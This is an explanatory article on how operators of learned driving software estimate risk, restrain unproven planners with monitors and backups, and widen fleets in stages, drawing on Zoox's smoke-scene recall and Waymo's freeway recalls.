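To estimate the risk from the driving software, Zoox weights its simulation results by how often its fleet meets each situation. For example, if a pedestrian steps in front of a car once every 10,000 miles and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 simulated cases, the estimated risk is one collision per 10 million miles.

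A single total makes releases easy to compare, but rare situations hardly change it. Suppose the invented fleet comes across a fire scene once every 3 million miles, and the learned planner injures someone every time. This adds only 0.33 injury crashes per million miles. If the planner also cut other injury crashes from 2 to 1.6 per million miles, the total would still fall, and the operator might never notice the problem with fires. To address this weakness, Zoox keeps a separate set of rare scenarios in which its robotaxi must do at least as well as a human driver.

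Zoox published this safety case in August 2026, about a month after recalling all 105 of its robotaxis. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car had driven into an active fire scene obscured by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that the scene had no cones around it and Zoox identified no injuries. The company sent corrected software to the cars on 15 July.

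The faulty software had been on public roads since 23 April, so if Zoox was already using the process it now describes, this version had passed it. Zoox found no similar event in its records, so it had no earlier incident of this kind to replay. But the problem was not unique to Zoox. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the regulator had documented several cases of robotaxis driving into emergency scenes. Developers can build simulated scenes from other companies' incidents as well as their own.

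The smoke incident doesn't prove that Zoox's risk estimate was wrong. The recall report mentions no collision, so the incident wouldn't add to a count of collisions, injuries and deaths. A car that blocks firefighters can still lead to deaths, which is a reason to track such events separately. Zoox keeps separate measures for near misses and operations.

In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, a Zoox vice president says 3 million miles of driving have given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance can test a prediction about ordinary collisions but is far too short to test one about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.03 deaths over the same distance at the average US rate.

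Outsiders can check more of Waymo's results than of the decisions that led to them. Waymo publishes downloadable files with the miles driven in each location and an identifier that links crashes to federal reports (Waymo, 2025). Anyone can use these files to recalculate crash rates after release, but they can't use them to find out how close a particular version came to failing one of the twelve criteria.

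Zoox has published its safety framework, but not its current risk estimate or how much safer than a human driver its target requires the vehicle to be, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Outsiders can criticise the method but can't check whether a release passed. Axios notes that the framework is not an independent certification and that the US has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles.

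Recall reports show some of the faults that a company's tests missed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), for example, concerns Zoox cars that unnecessarily crossed lane lines at or near intersections while running software used from March to December 2025. The reports can leave out important details, such as the cause, which Zoox left blank in its report on the smoke incident. They also don't list the faults that a company found before release, so outsiders can't work out what share of faults its tests catch.

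## Can the new component be restrained while it is unproven?

Zoox's recalled software was on public roads for about twelve weeks before the company replaced it. Tests before release will miss some faults, so it matters how much harm a faulty component can do in use. The fleet operator can restrict the learned planner to advising a person, keep its actions within fixed limits, or let it drive freely with a simpler planner ready to take over.

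### Advice to a person

In 2016, the AI company DeepMind and its owner Google developed a learned system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, so a bad one did no harm if they noticed it. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system saved around 40% of cooling energy.

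The staff learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they also complained that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

Limiting a new component to giving advice is a useful restraint only if the person advised has time to judge the advice and knows enough to reject it. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again before deciding. A car at 20 m/s (45 mph) covers 40 metres in the two seconds that a driver might need to consider a suggestion, so a learned planner can't usefully advise on steering or braking. It could advise on slower decisions, such as whether to avoid a flooded street.

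### Fixed limits on actions

By 2018, DeepMind's system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of combinations of settings, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that stayed within a list of safety limits. It discarded any combination whose effects it could not predict confidently. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the learned system broke a limit, the controls switched automatically to a neutral state, and staff could return to the old rules at any time.

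DeepMind limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Cooling efficiency was 12% above its past level when direct control launched and about 30% above it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to additional training data, and they planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. These figures come from the developer and compare the system with the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain. They measure energy use, not how often the cooling failed.

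A later test in two commercial buildings allowed a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes alternating daily between a learned controller and the building's rule-based one, so that both faced similar weather. The learned controller used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned controller kept to the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based one, but these were two field experiments and not a lasting rollout.

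Luo and colleagues distinguish between limits on actions and limits on results. Software can always enforce a limit on an action, such as a minimum setting for the water temperature, by rejecting any value outside it. Enforcing a limit on a result, such as the temperature an hour later, depends on a prediction, and they could not guarantee that the building would stay within such limits. They could only discard actions that their model predicted would break one.

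The operator of a self-driving fleet can guarantee that a learned planner never commands more than 15 m/s, but not that a car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian, because that also depends on the pedestrian. The speed limit is still valuable because it gives the car more time to avoid a crash, and a crash at 15 m/s involves 44% less kinetic energy than one at 20 m/s. But some limits can cause crashes. For example, if the operator caps braking to keep rides comfortable, the car may be unable to stop for a child.

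### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance pairs an unproven component with a trusted monitor and a trusted backup, which takes over when the monitor detects that the component has left a safe range. An early design, the Simplex architecture, was meant to reduce the risk of replacing working software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) reports that many factories and defence systems kept outdated software because an upgrade might bring the whole operation down. In one example, a factory refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production.

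Many critical systems run copies of the same software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues describe an "upgrade paradox": if engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect, but if they upgrade two, the system follows the new version even when a bug makes its output wrong.

Simplex has an unproven controller, a trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. The monitor checks whether the machine stays in a safe condition. It doesn't require the controllers to agree, since a better controller will often act differently. Engineers first run a new controller in shadow mode and put it in control only after its output settles. In a demonstration, software balanced an upright pole while audience members could insert any bug into the new controller. Sha and colleagues report that the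 changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the same idea with a simpler case, sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add or remove any, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

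A steering or braking command is harder to check because often nobody can say whether a single command is correct. Under the switching rule, the monitor therefore allows a command only if the trusted controller could still recover from the resulting situation. If the trusted controller might not be able to recover, the monitor rejects the command and the trusted controller takes over.

Trusted parts can restrain an unproven controller only if its faults can't corrupt them, they always run in time, and they work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed could happen. A fault outside those assumptions can still defeat the arrangement.

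Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. For safety, the new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old control laws can handle.

### When the backup has to take over

Suppose a learned planner is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can only brake in a straight line, at 5 m/s², and it takes 0.5 seconds to take control. If the car holds its speed during this delay, the smallest gap from which the backup can still stop is

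gap = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

This gives 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 10 = 50 metres. The monitor has to act before the gap falls to 50 metres, even though the car hasn't yet done anything visibly wrong.

| Situation | Travelled during the delay | Braking distance | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s on a dry road | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s on a dry road | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |
| 20 m/s on a slippery road, braking at 2.5 m/s² | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |
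| 20 m/s on a dry road, with a person who needs 2 s to take over | 40 m | 40 m | 80 m |

The monitor must also allow for the car's movement before the next check. At a steady 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres between checks made every 0.1 seconds, so the monitor must act before the gap falls below 52 metres. If the planner commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will be slightly faster at the next check and need more room to stop, so the monitor must reject the command at any gap below about 53.4 metres. A real system would add a margin for errors in measuring the gap, the speed and the grip of the road.

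*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between filtering, switching and latched designs for intervening. In this example, a filter would change the planner's command only as much as necessary, perhaps by blocking acceleration. A switching design would brake until the danger had passed and then return control to the planner. A latched design would keep the backup in control until a further condition was met, such as approval from the operator's staff.

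Switching abruptly to a backup controller can make a system less useful, because it interrupts what the main controller was doing. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blends the two controllers' commands instead. Its software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. While the aircraft is far from its limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged, and as it approaches a limit, the software mixes in more of the backup's commands. The team tested this on a modified F-16 fighter in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and airspace even when the pilot tried to break them. The main controller in these flights was a human pilot, so they did not test the method on a learned controller.

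### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The same aircraft, the X-62A, has also flown under the control of learned software. A system of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting, because things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. He also said every test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

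The first 12 flights, in December 2022, were against simulated opponents. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, the safety trips let one team change its software after a flight and fly the new version within hours. Restraint can therefore speed up development as well as limit harm. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 flights, with over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, and had flown mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to switch off the learned software during the dogfights.

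This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the result would be consistent with pilots having to step in on up to 13% of flights. The evidence also covers only the pilots' own switch, not the automatic trips. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the learned software won. The flights therefore provide better evidence about the restraints than about the software's skill.

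The programme has since grown. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which learned software on the X-62A used live sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts. In July 2026, the US military research agency DARPA (2026) announced tests of a learned controller in a standard F-16 with added equipment. The pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

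A flight test is a much easier setting for a backup than a city street. Hobbs and colleagues planned a hypothetical test of a learned controller in formation flight. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and good weather, within set altitudes that rule out hitting the ground, and with no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft. The layers of protection are a filter for collisions and airspace limits, the safety trips, and a safety pilot. A driverless taxi has far less empty space around it and usually nobody at the controls.

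### Checking layers in cars

Developers of driverless cars have readily adopted independent safety monitors, according to Bishop and colleagues. Salako and Muhammad describe a general layout called Doer/Checker/Fallback. The doer is the main driving software, typically learned, which detects objects, predicts their movements and proposes a path. The checker examines the proposed path and some of the steps that led to it. A selector then approves the path, rejects it or switches to the fallback, which brings the car to a low-risk state such as a stop. The combined planner that Le Large and colleagues tested on nuPlan similarly rejects paths that would cause a collision, though only in simulation.

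The invented fleet's rule-based planner could serve as a fallback, but its rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles was measured in situations that it got into by itself. If the learned planner pulls into a tight gap and then hands over control, the old planner may have to drive in conditions that it has always avoided. The Boeing 777's designers addressed this problem by keeping the new controller within the range that the old one could handle. Doing the same for the fleet would mean keeping the learned planner out of some tight gaps and giving up part of the benefit of a more capable planner.

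### When the monitor or the backup is wrong

A monitor can fail together with the planner if both rely on the same sensors or the same detection software. If both overestimate the distance to the obstacle by 10 metres in the braking example, the monitor would switch to the backup when the obstacle is actually 40 metres away, and the car would hit it at 10 m/s. An extra 10 metres of margin would prevent this crash. If the detection software misses the obstacle completely, no margin helps, and the car hits it at 20 m/s.

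Giving the monitor its own sensors and software makes a shared failure less likely. The monitor can also have a simpler task than the planner, because it only has to detect whether something solid is in the way, not whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist. But separate sensors can still fail in the same conditions. For example, heavy smoke could hide an obstacle from both a camera and a lidar.

The backup manoeuvre can itself be dangerous in traffic. If the car brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², a driver 20 metres behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard will run into it, because that driver needs a gap of 30 metres. If the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the same driver, still braking at 5 m/s², can stop in time. But the monitor then has to act at 90 metres instead of 50, so it will intervene more often in situations the planner would have handled. A stop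 can also leave the car somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing. A more capable backup could choose between braking, changing lanes and pulling over, but it would be harder to verify.

Unnecessary takeovers are a drawback even when the backup is perfect. A planner that intends to change lanes 45 metres before the obstacle may be driving safely, but the monitor will stop it at 50. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety layer for simulated robot arms reduced violations by 98 to 100% on five of six tasks. It did this by discarding most of the robot's actions, partly because the researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the work area. The robot completed none of its tasks. The original measure counted only violations, so a safety layer that stopped the robot entirely would have received a perfect score.

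In a car, needless braking can also injure people. Suppose the fleet's monitor prevents three-quarters of the learned planner's injury crashes but brakes needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 100 of these stops causes an injury crash. The needless stops then add one injury crash per million miles.

| Learned planner's injury crashes per million miles without the monitor | Crashes the monitor fails to prevent | Crashes from needless braking | Total with the monitor |
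|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The monitor halves the crash rate of the bad planner but makes the good one more dangerous, so its value depends on how bad the planner is, which the operator doesn't yet know. The operator can at least estimate the number of needless stops beforehand by running the monitor without letting it act. Hobbs and colleagues mention an earlier flight test, Have Raider, in which an automatic collision avoidance system recorded when it would have acted but did not intervene, while a safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions.

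### Human supervisors

A human supervisor can notice problems that no engineer thought to include in a monitor, but only while paying attention. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, the learned planner makes a mistake that requires a takeover. In a car that covers 150 miles a day, the supervisor would wait 67 days on average for the first one, and then have perhaps two seconds to react. As the planner improves, the supervisor gets less practice. A record without takeovers can't show whether the planner made no mistakes or the supervisor missed some that happened to cause no harm.

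The X-62A tests avoided much of this problem. Safety pilots were on board for planned test flights and expected the manoeuvres, and the automatic trips did not depend on their attention. The fleet operator could copy this with short shifts and an automatic monitor that acts first. This is practical for a trial group of 40 cars, but for all 4,000 it would be very expensive and would remove the main advantage of driverless cars.

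### Measuring the monitor with its planner

Bishop and colleagues argue that testing a good monitor once doesn't justify relying on it for every later planner, because nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it guards. They conclude that adding a monitor doesn't reduce the effort needed to demonstrate safety statistically.

Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes caused by late braking but only 10% of other crashes. The operator tests the monitor with planner A, then replaces A with planner B, which has half as many crashes as A when neither has a monitor.

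| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles without the monitor | 4 | 2 |
| Share caused by late braking | 80% | 20% |
| Share that the monitor prevents | 74% | 26% |
| Injury crashes per million miles with the monitor | 1.04 | 1.48 |

Planner B crashes less often without the monitor, but the fleet, which uses the monitor, would have more crashes with it. Planner B has far fewer late-braking crashes (0.4 per million miles instead of 3.2), but the monitor already prevented most of those. Its other crashes, which the monitor rarely prevents, double from 0.8 to 1.6 per million miles. An operator who assumed that the monitor would still prevent 74% of crashes would expect 0.52 per million miles, about a third of the true figure.

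For some hazards, engineers can give a stronger guarantee. If the monitor measures the gap correctly and the brakes work as assumed, the car will stop before a stationary obstacle whichever planner is in use, just as the sorting system is correct whichever fast program it uses. This guarantee can justify more confidence before the test drives begin, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. But it covers only the hazards the engineers described, so the operator still has to drive the combined system long enough to find out how often other hazards cause injuries.

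## How fast can its use be widened?

Tests, monitors and backups leave some risk that only real driving can reveal. The fleet operator might therefore start with a pilot of 40 supervised cars on city streets. If the cars do well, the operator can add more, let them drive in more places and conditions, or remove the supervisors.

### More cars, more places, no supervisor

Adding cars on the same streets increases the miles driven but does not in itself change the crash rate per mile, so crashes can increase even while the rate improves. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, although the rate per million miles is falling.

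Widening the operating domain can change the injury crash rate, and the record from the old domain may not show by how much. Suppose the learned planner has 1 injury crash per million miles in the city and 10 on freeways. If freeways make up a tenth of the fleet's driving, the overall rate is 1.9, still below the incumbent's 2. As in the earlier example of fire scenes, someone who looked only at the overall rate would miss the danger on freeways.

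Crashes may increase when the operator removes supervisors, because they no longer correct the planner's mistakes. If the planner makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and supervisors catch 99 of them, the operator will record at most one crash per million miles. Without supervisors, there could be 100. The operator can better estimate the crash rate without supervisors by simulating what each car would have done if the supervisor had not taken over.

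If the operator makes two of these changes in the same week and the crash rate rises, it will struggle to tell which one caused the rise. It could try freeways with supervisors first, then remove the supervisors, and only then add cars.

### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast an operator can add units if nothing else changes. They define the confidence horizon as the amount of future operation before the chance of a mishap exceeds an acceptable limit. A claim about the next year needs much less evidence than a claim about a very low crash rate over a fleet's whole life.

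Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault and will therefore never cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, each demand (a trip, for example) has some unknown chance q of causing a mishap. The system has now completed T demands without a mishap, and the operator wants to run it for another kT demands.

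A faulty system completes the first T demands without a mishap with probability x = (1 − q)^T, and it completes all of the past and future demands with probability x^(k+1). The chance that it survives the past and then fails in the future is the difference between the two. Bayes' theorem gives

chance of a mishap in the next kT demands = (1 − P) × (x − x^(k+1)) / [P + (1 − P) × x]

The denominator is the total probability of a past without mishaps, whether or not the system is faulty. Since the assessor doesn't know q, the method again assumes the worst case, which is the value of x between 0 and 1 that makes the result largest. As before, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have caused no mishap so far but frequent enough to cause one later.

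For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst value of x is about 0.69. At that value, the probability that the system is faulty has fallen from 10% to 7.1%, and a faulty system has an 84% chance of failing in the next 5T demands. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a mishap. The table shows the result for other values of k, and the prior confidence an assessor would need to be 95% confident of no mishap, as calculated by Bishop and colleagues.

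| Future operation as a multiple of the past (k) | Worst-case chance of a mishap if P = 0.9 | P needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.95 |

The risk in the middle column never exceeds 10%, because only a faulty system can fail and the assessor initially put the probability of a fault at 10%. The past record hardly helps in predicting a long period of operation, so the assessor needs almost as much confidence before the first trip as afterwards. It helps a great deal when the period is short. An assessor who was initially only 50% confident that the system had no faults can still be 95% sure of no mishap if future operation is a fifth as long as past operation.

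Suppose the mishap is a death caused by the learned planner, and the operator is 90% confident that the planner has no fault that could cause one. The pilot group of 40 cars drives 600,000 miles in 100 days without a death. With k = 5, the horizon is 3 million miles. The pilot group would take another 500 days to drive that far, but the whole fleet would take only five days.

The formula still allows quick growth. After a month with 40 cars, the operator could run 200 cars for a month, then 1,200, and all 4,000 in the fourth month, with a worst-case risk of 6% at each increase. But the first month has no past operation to support it, so its worst-case risk is the full 10%.

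### Why the horizon is shorter for a growing fleet

If the fleet stays the same size, k = 5 means that one year without a mishap supports five more. If new cars join at a constant rate, the same amount of future driving takes less time. After t years, the number of cars is proportional to t, and the total distance they have driven is proportional to t². Together, past driving and the horizon come to (k + 1) times past driving. If the horizon lasts h years, then

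(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, h is 1.45t, so a year without a mishap supports about another year and a half. The number of cars added each month cancels out, so the horizon is the same whether a factory delivers ten cars a month or a thousand.

Speeding up production shortens the horizon. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, the horizon after five years of steady production is 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then quadruples production, it drops to 4.5 years and takes until year eight to recover. The drop is larger when production first begins. In another example, five vehicles run for two years, which would support ten more years at that fleet size. If the manufacturer then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps it above 15 months, which leaves more time to gather evidence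 before the next decision.

### Koopman's objection

Engineers call this bootstrapping: a little safe operation justifies more, which then provides more evidence. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the usual form of it in *SCSC Talk* (2022). He argues that relying on mishap-free testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even if the bootstrapping argument also assumes that the system is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in staged releases of software updates.

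The formula partly supports him. In the worst case above, a long period without a mishap reduced the probability of a fault only from 10% to 7.1%. If the planner is faulty, the operator may find out only when somebody gets hurt, possibly a pedestrian who never agreed to take part in a test.

Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. For the invented fleet, this could mean that the operator writes down, before the first freeway trip, why it expects freeway driving to be safe. It might claim that the planner recognises closed lanes and that remote staff can stop a car within a certain time. The operator would then test these claims at each stage. If a single car drove between the cones into a closed lane, the first claim would be false, and the operator would stop widening the fleet's use even if nobody was hurt.

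This uses events that are much more common than deaths. Bishop and colleagues describe related work in which Koopman and others combine leading indicators, such as near misses, with lagging indicators, such as crashes. Under the US standard UL 4600, developers similarly update the safety case with feedback from operation. But a safety case can omit a hazard that nobody thought of, and it doesn't specify how many cars the operator should add. However good the argument is, some of its claims won't be fully tested until the cars are on public roads.

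Bishop and colleagues acknowledge limits that bring them closer to Koopman's position. They think a high probability of no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple safety system on a mining truck, but not for a car sold to the public. For such a car, they suggest starting instead with confidence that the mishap rate is very low, which gives nearly the same result for a short time. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that test cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and requires a 90% chance of no mishap. This gives k = 3, so the developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, then keep those nine running for about 4.3 months. The approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres.

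The method also requires the car and the mix of driving conditions to stay the same. Developers upgrade self-driving cars so often that the method applies only between upgrades, unless they can show that an upgrade doesn't reduce safety. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence the method has built up. Even a sufficiently safe fleet will eventually have one, so for ordinary cars Bishop and colleagues recommend the method only for the early period. They still regard gradual deployment as the only sure way to collect evidence of sufficient safety.

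### What a pilot group can reveal

A pilot group is useful only if a fault is likely to appear in it before the operator widens use further. Suppose the learned planner has a fault that causes one injury crash per million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in m million miles is 1 − e^(−m).

| Cars with the new planner | Chance within 10 days | Chance within 100 days | Days needed for a 95% chance |
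|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1% of the fleet) | 6% | 45% | 500 |
| 200 (5%) | 26% | 95% | 100 |
| 1,000 (25%) | 78% | over 99.9% | 20 |
| 4,000 (100%) | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 5 |

A group of any size needs about 3 million miles for a 95% chance of finding the fault, and would have three crashes from it over that distance on average. A small group therefore doesn't reduce the harm done before the fault is found, but it does reduce the harm done afterwards if the operator needs time to understand and remove it. If this takes 30 days, the full fleet has 18 more of these crashes, and a group of 200 cars has about one.

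The operator also has to recognise that a new fault caused the crash. If the planner otherwise crashes as often as the incumbent, 200 cars would have six ordinary injury crashes in 100 days and three from the fault. A total of nine would not be strong evidence of a fault, because a planner that averages six would have nine or more about 15% of the time. Engineers who reconstruct each crash might find the fault after the first crash it causes.

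### Choosing the cars

These chances apply only if the pilot cars encounter the dangerous situation as often as the rest of the fleet does. Suppose the fault causes crashes only in heavy rain, which accounts for 5% of the fleet's driving but 1% of the pilot group's. The 200 pilot cars then have a 45% chance of revealing the fault within 100 days, instead of 95%.

The operator could get a more representative group by choosing cars at random within each city, shift and hardware version. The remaining cars would keep the incumbent and serve as a comparison group on the same streets in the same weather. The operator could also send extra pilot cars into rare conditions, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it estimates the overall rate.

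Starting with a representative group of vehicles conflicts with the usual advice to start where driving is easy. One compromise is to start on easy roads to catch obvious faults, then test on a representative group before deciding about the whole fleet.

### When to stop

A stopping rule sets in advance which pilot results lead to rollback, which allow the next stage, and who decides. Without one, the operator can always find a reason to continue. Managers may blame the weather for a bad week or widen use early after a good one. The rule should also define what counts as an event, because operators may be tempted to reclassify a crash afterward.

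Stopping at the first injury crash would be a poor rule for the invented fleet, because even a learned planner with half the incumbent's crash rate has a 95% chance of at least one injury crash in 3 million miles. A rule based on the daily crash rate would be no better, since one crash on the first day in a group of 200 cars gives a rate of 33 per million miles.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, one test of a planner that is just as good as the incumbent has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the operator tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%.

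Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The operator compares two possible rates, for example the incumbent's 2 injury crashes per million miles and an unacceptable 4. After n crashes in m million miles, it calculates how much better the higher rate explains the data:

ratio = 2^n × e^(−2m)

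Each crash doubles the ratio, because a crash is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each mile without a crash lowers the ratio slightly. The operator rolls back if the ratio reaches 19, widens use if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues the pilot. With these limits, the chance of each kind of wrong decision is about 5%. If the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, however often the operator checks.

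| Pilot miles so far | Widen if injury crashes are at most | Roll back if they are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | too early | 6 |
| 1 million | too early | 8 |
| 2 million | 1 | 11 |
| 3 million | 4 | 13 |
| 5 million | 10 | 19 |

On average, the test needs about 4.3 million miles if the candidate's true rate is 2, and about 3.4 million if it is 4. A test that checks the results only once, at the end, would need about 8 million miles to be equally reliable. With 200 cars, the pilot would last about 145 days on average in the first case and 115 in the second, instead of about 270.

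A planner that passes may still be worse than the incumbent, because the test only compares a rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles with a rate of 4. A planner with a rate of 2.5 would pass about three times in four. Testing also delays the benefit of a better planner. If the new planner's true rate is 1, the pilot takes about 75 days, during which the other 3,800 cars have about 43 injury crashes that the new planner would have prevented. A larger pilot group would shorten the wait, and it is easier to justify if the operator can roll back within a day.

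The test treats crashes as independent and gives every injury crash the same weight. A stopping rule therefore needs separate limits for serious events that rarely cause injuries, such as blocking an ambulance or entering a closed lane. Waymo's freeway experience shows why these limits matter.

### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo widened its operating domain in stages. It had tested on freeways in Phoenix since 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). On 12 November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with riders who had signed up to try new features. Miami and Austin followed. At the launch, a Waymo engineering director pointed out that crashes are more severe at higher speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US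 first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

The first events that led to a recall came five months later. Waymo describes them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

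In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all those able to drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. By 29 June every car had the update. According to the recall report, the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, did not report this until 29 July. Waymo may have brought the service back gradually.

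The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times, according to a later recall notice cited in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). On 6 November Waymo made a change to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

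By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had two other incidents to consider, both described in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone. The next day, one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In this maneuver, called a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that human drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually slow down and stay behind the police.

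On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five markets the same day, though it continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The intersection recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the update for intersections but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

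*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of recalled cars at 4,488 on 30 November. Waymo had not announced a return to freeways by then.

### What the stages caught and missed

The stages limited the harm in some ways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall. In May it took only a day to restrict freeway driving, and it didn't have to restore old software or stop its city service. Narrowing the operating domain can be the fastest form of rollback for a fleet operator.

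But more than a year of testing and a limited public opening did not prevent the problem. Either the tests did not reveal it, or Waymo believed it had solved it. The fixes also seem to have been too narrow. Cars in the Bay Area drove between cones after the events at ramp closures in Phoenix, and entries continued in the autumn after the June update. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV stressed that the November incidents followed both an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo has also had to correct how its cars respond to flooded streets and stopped school buses.

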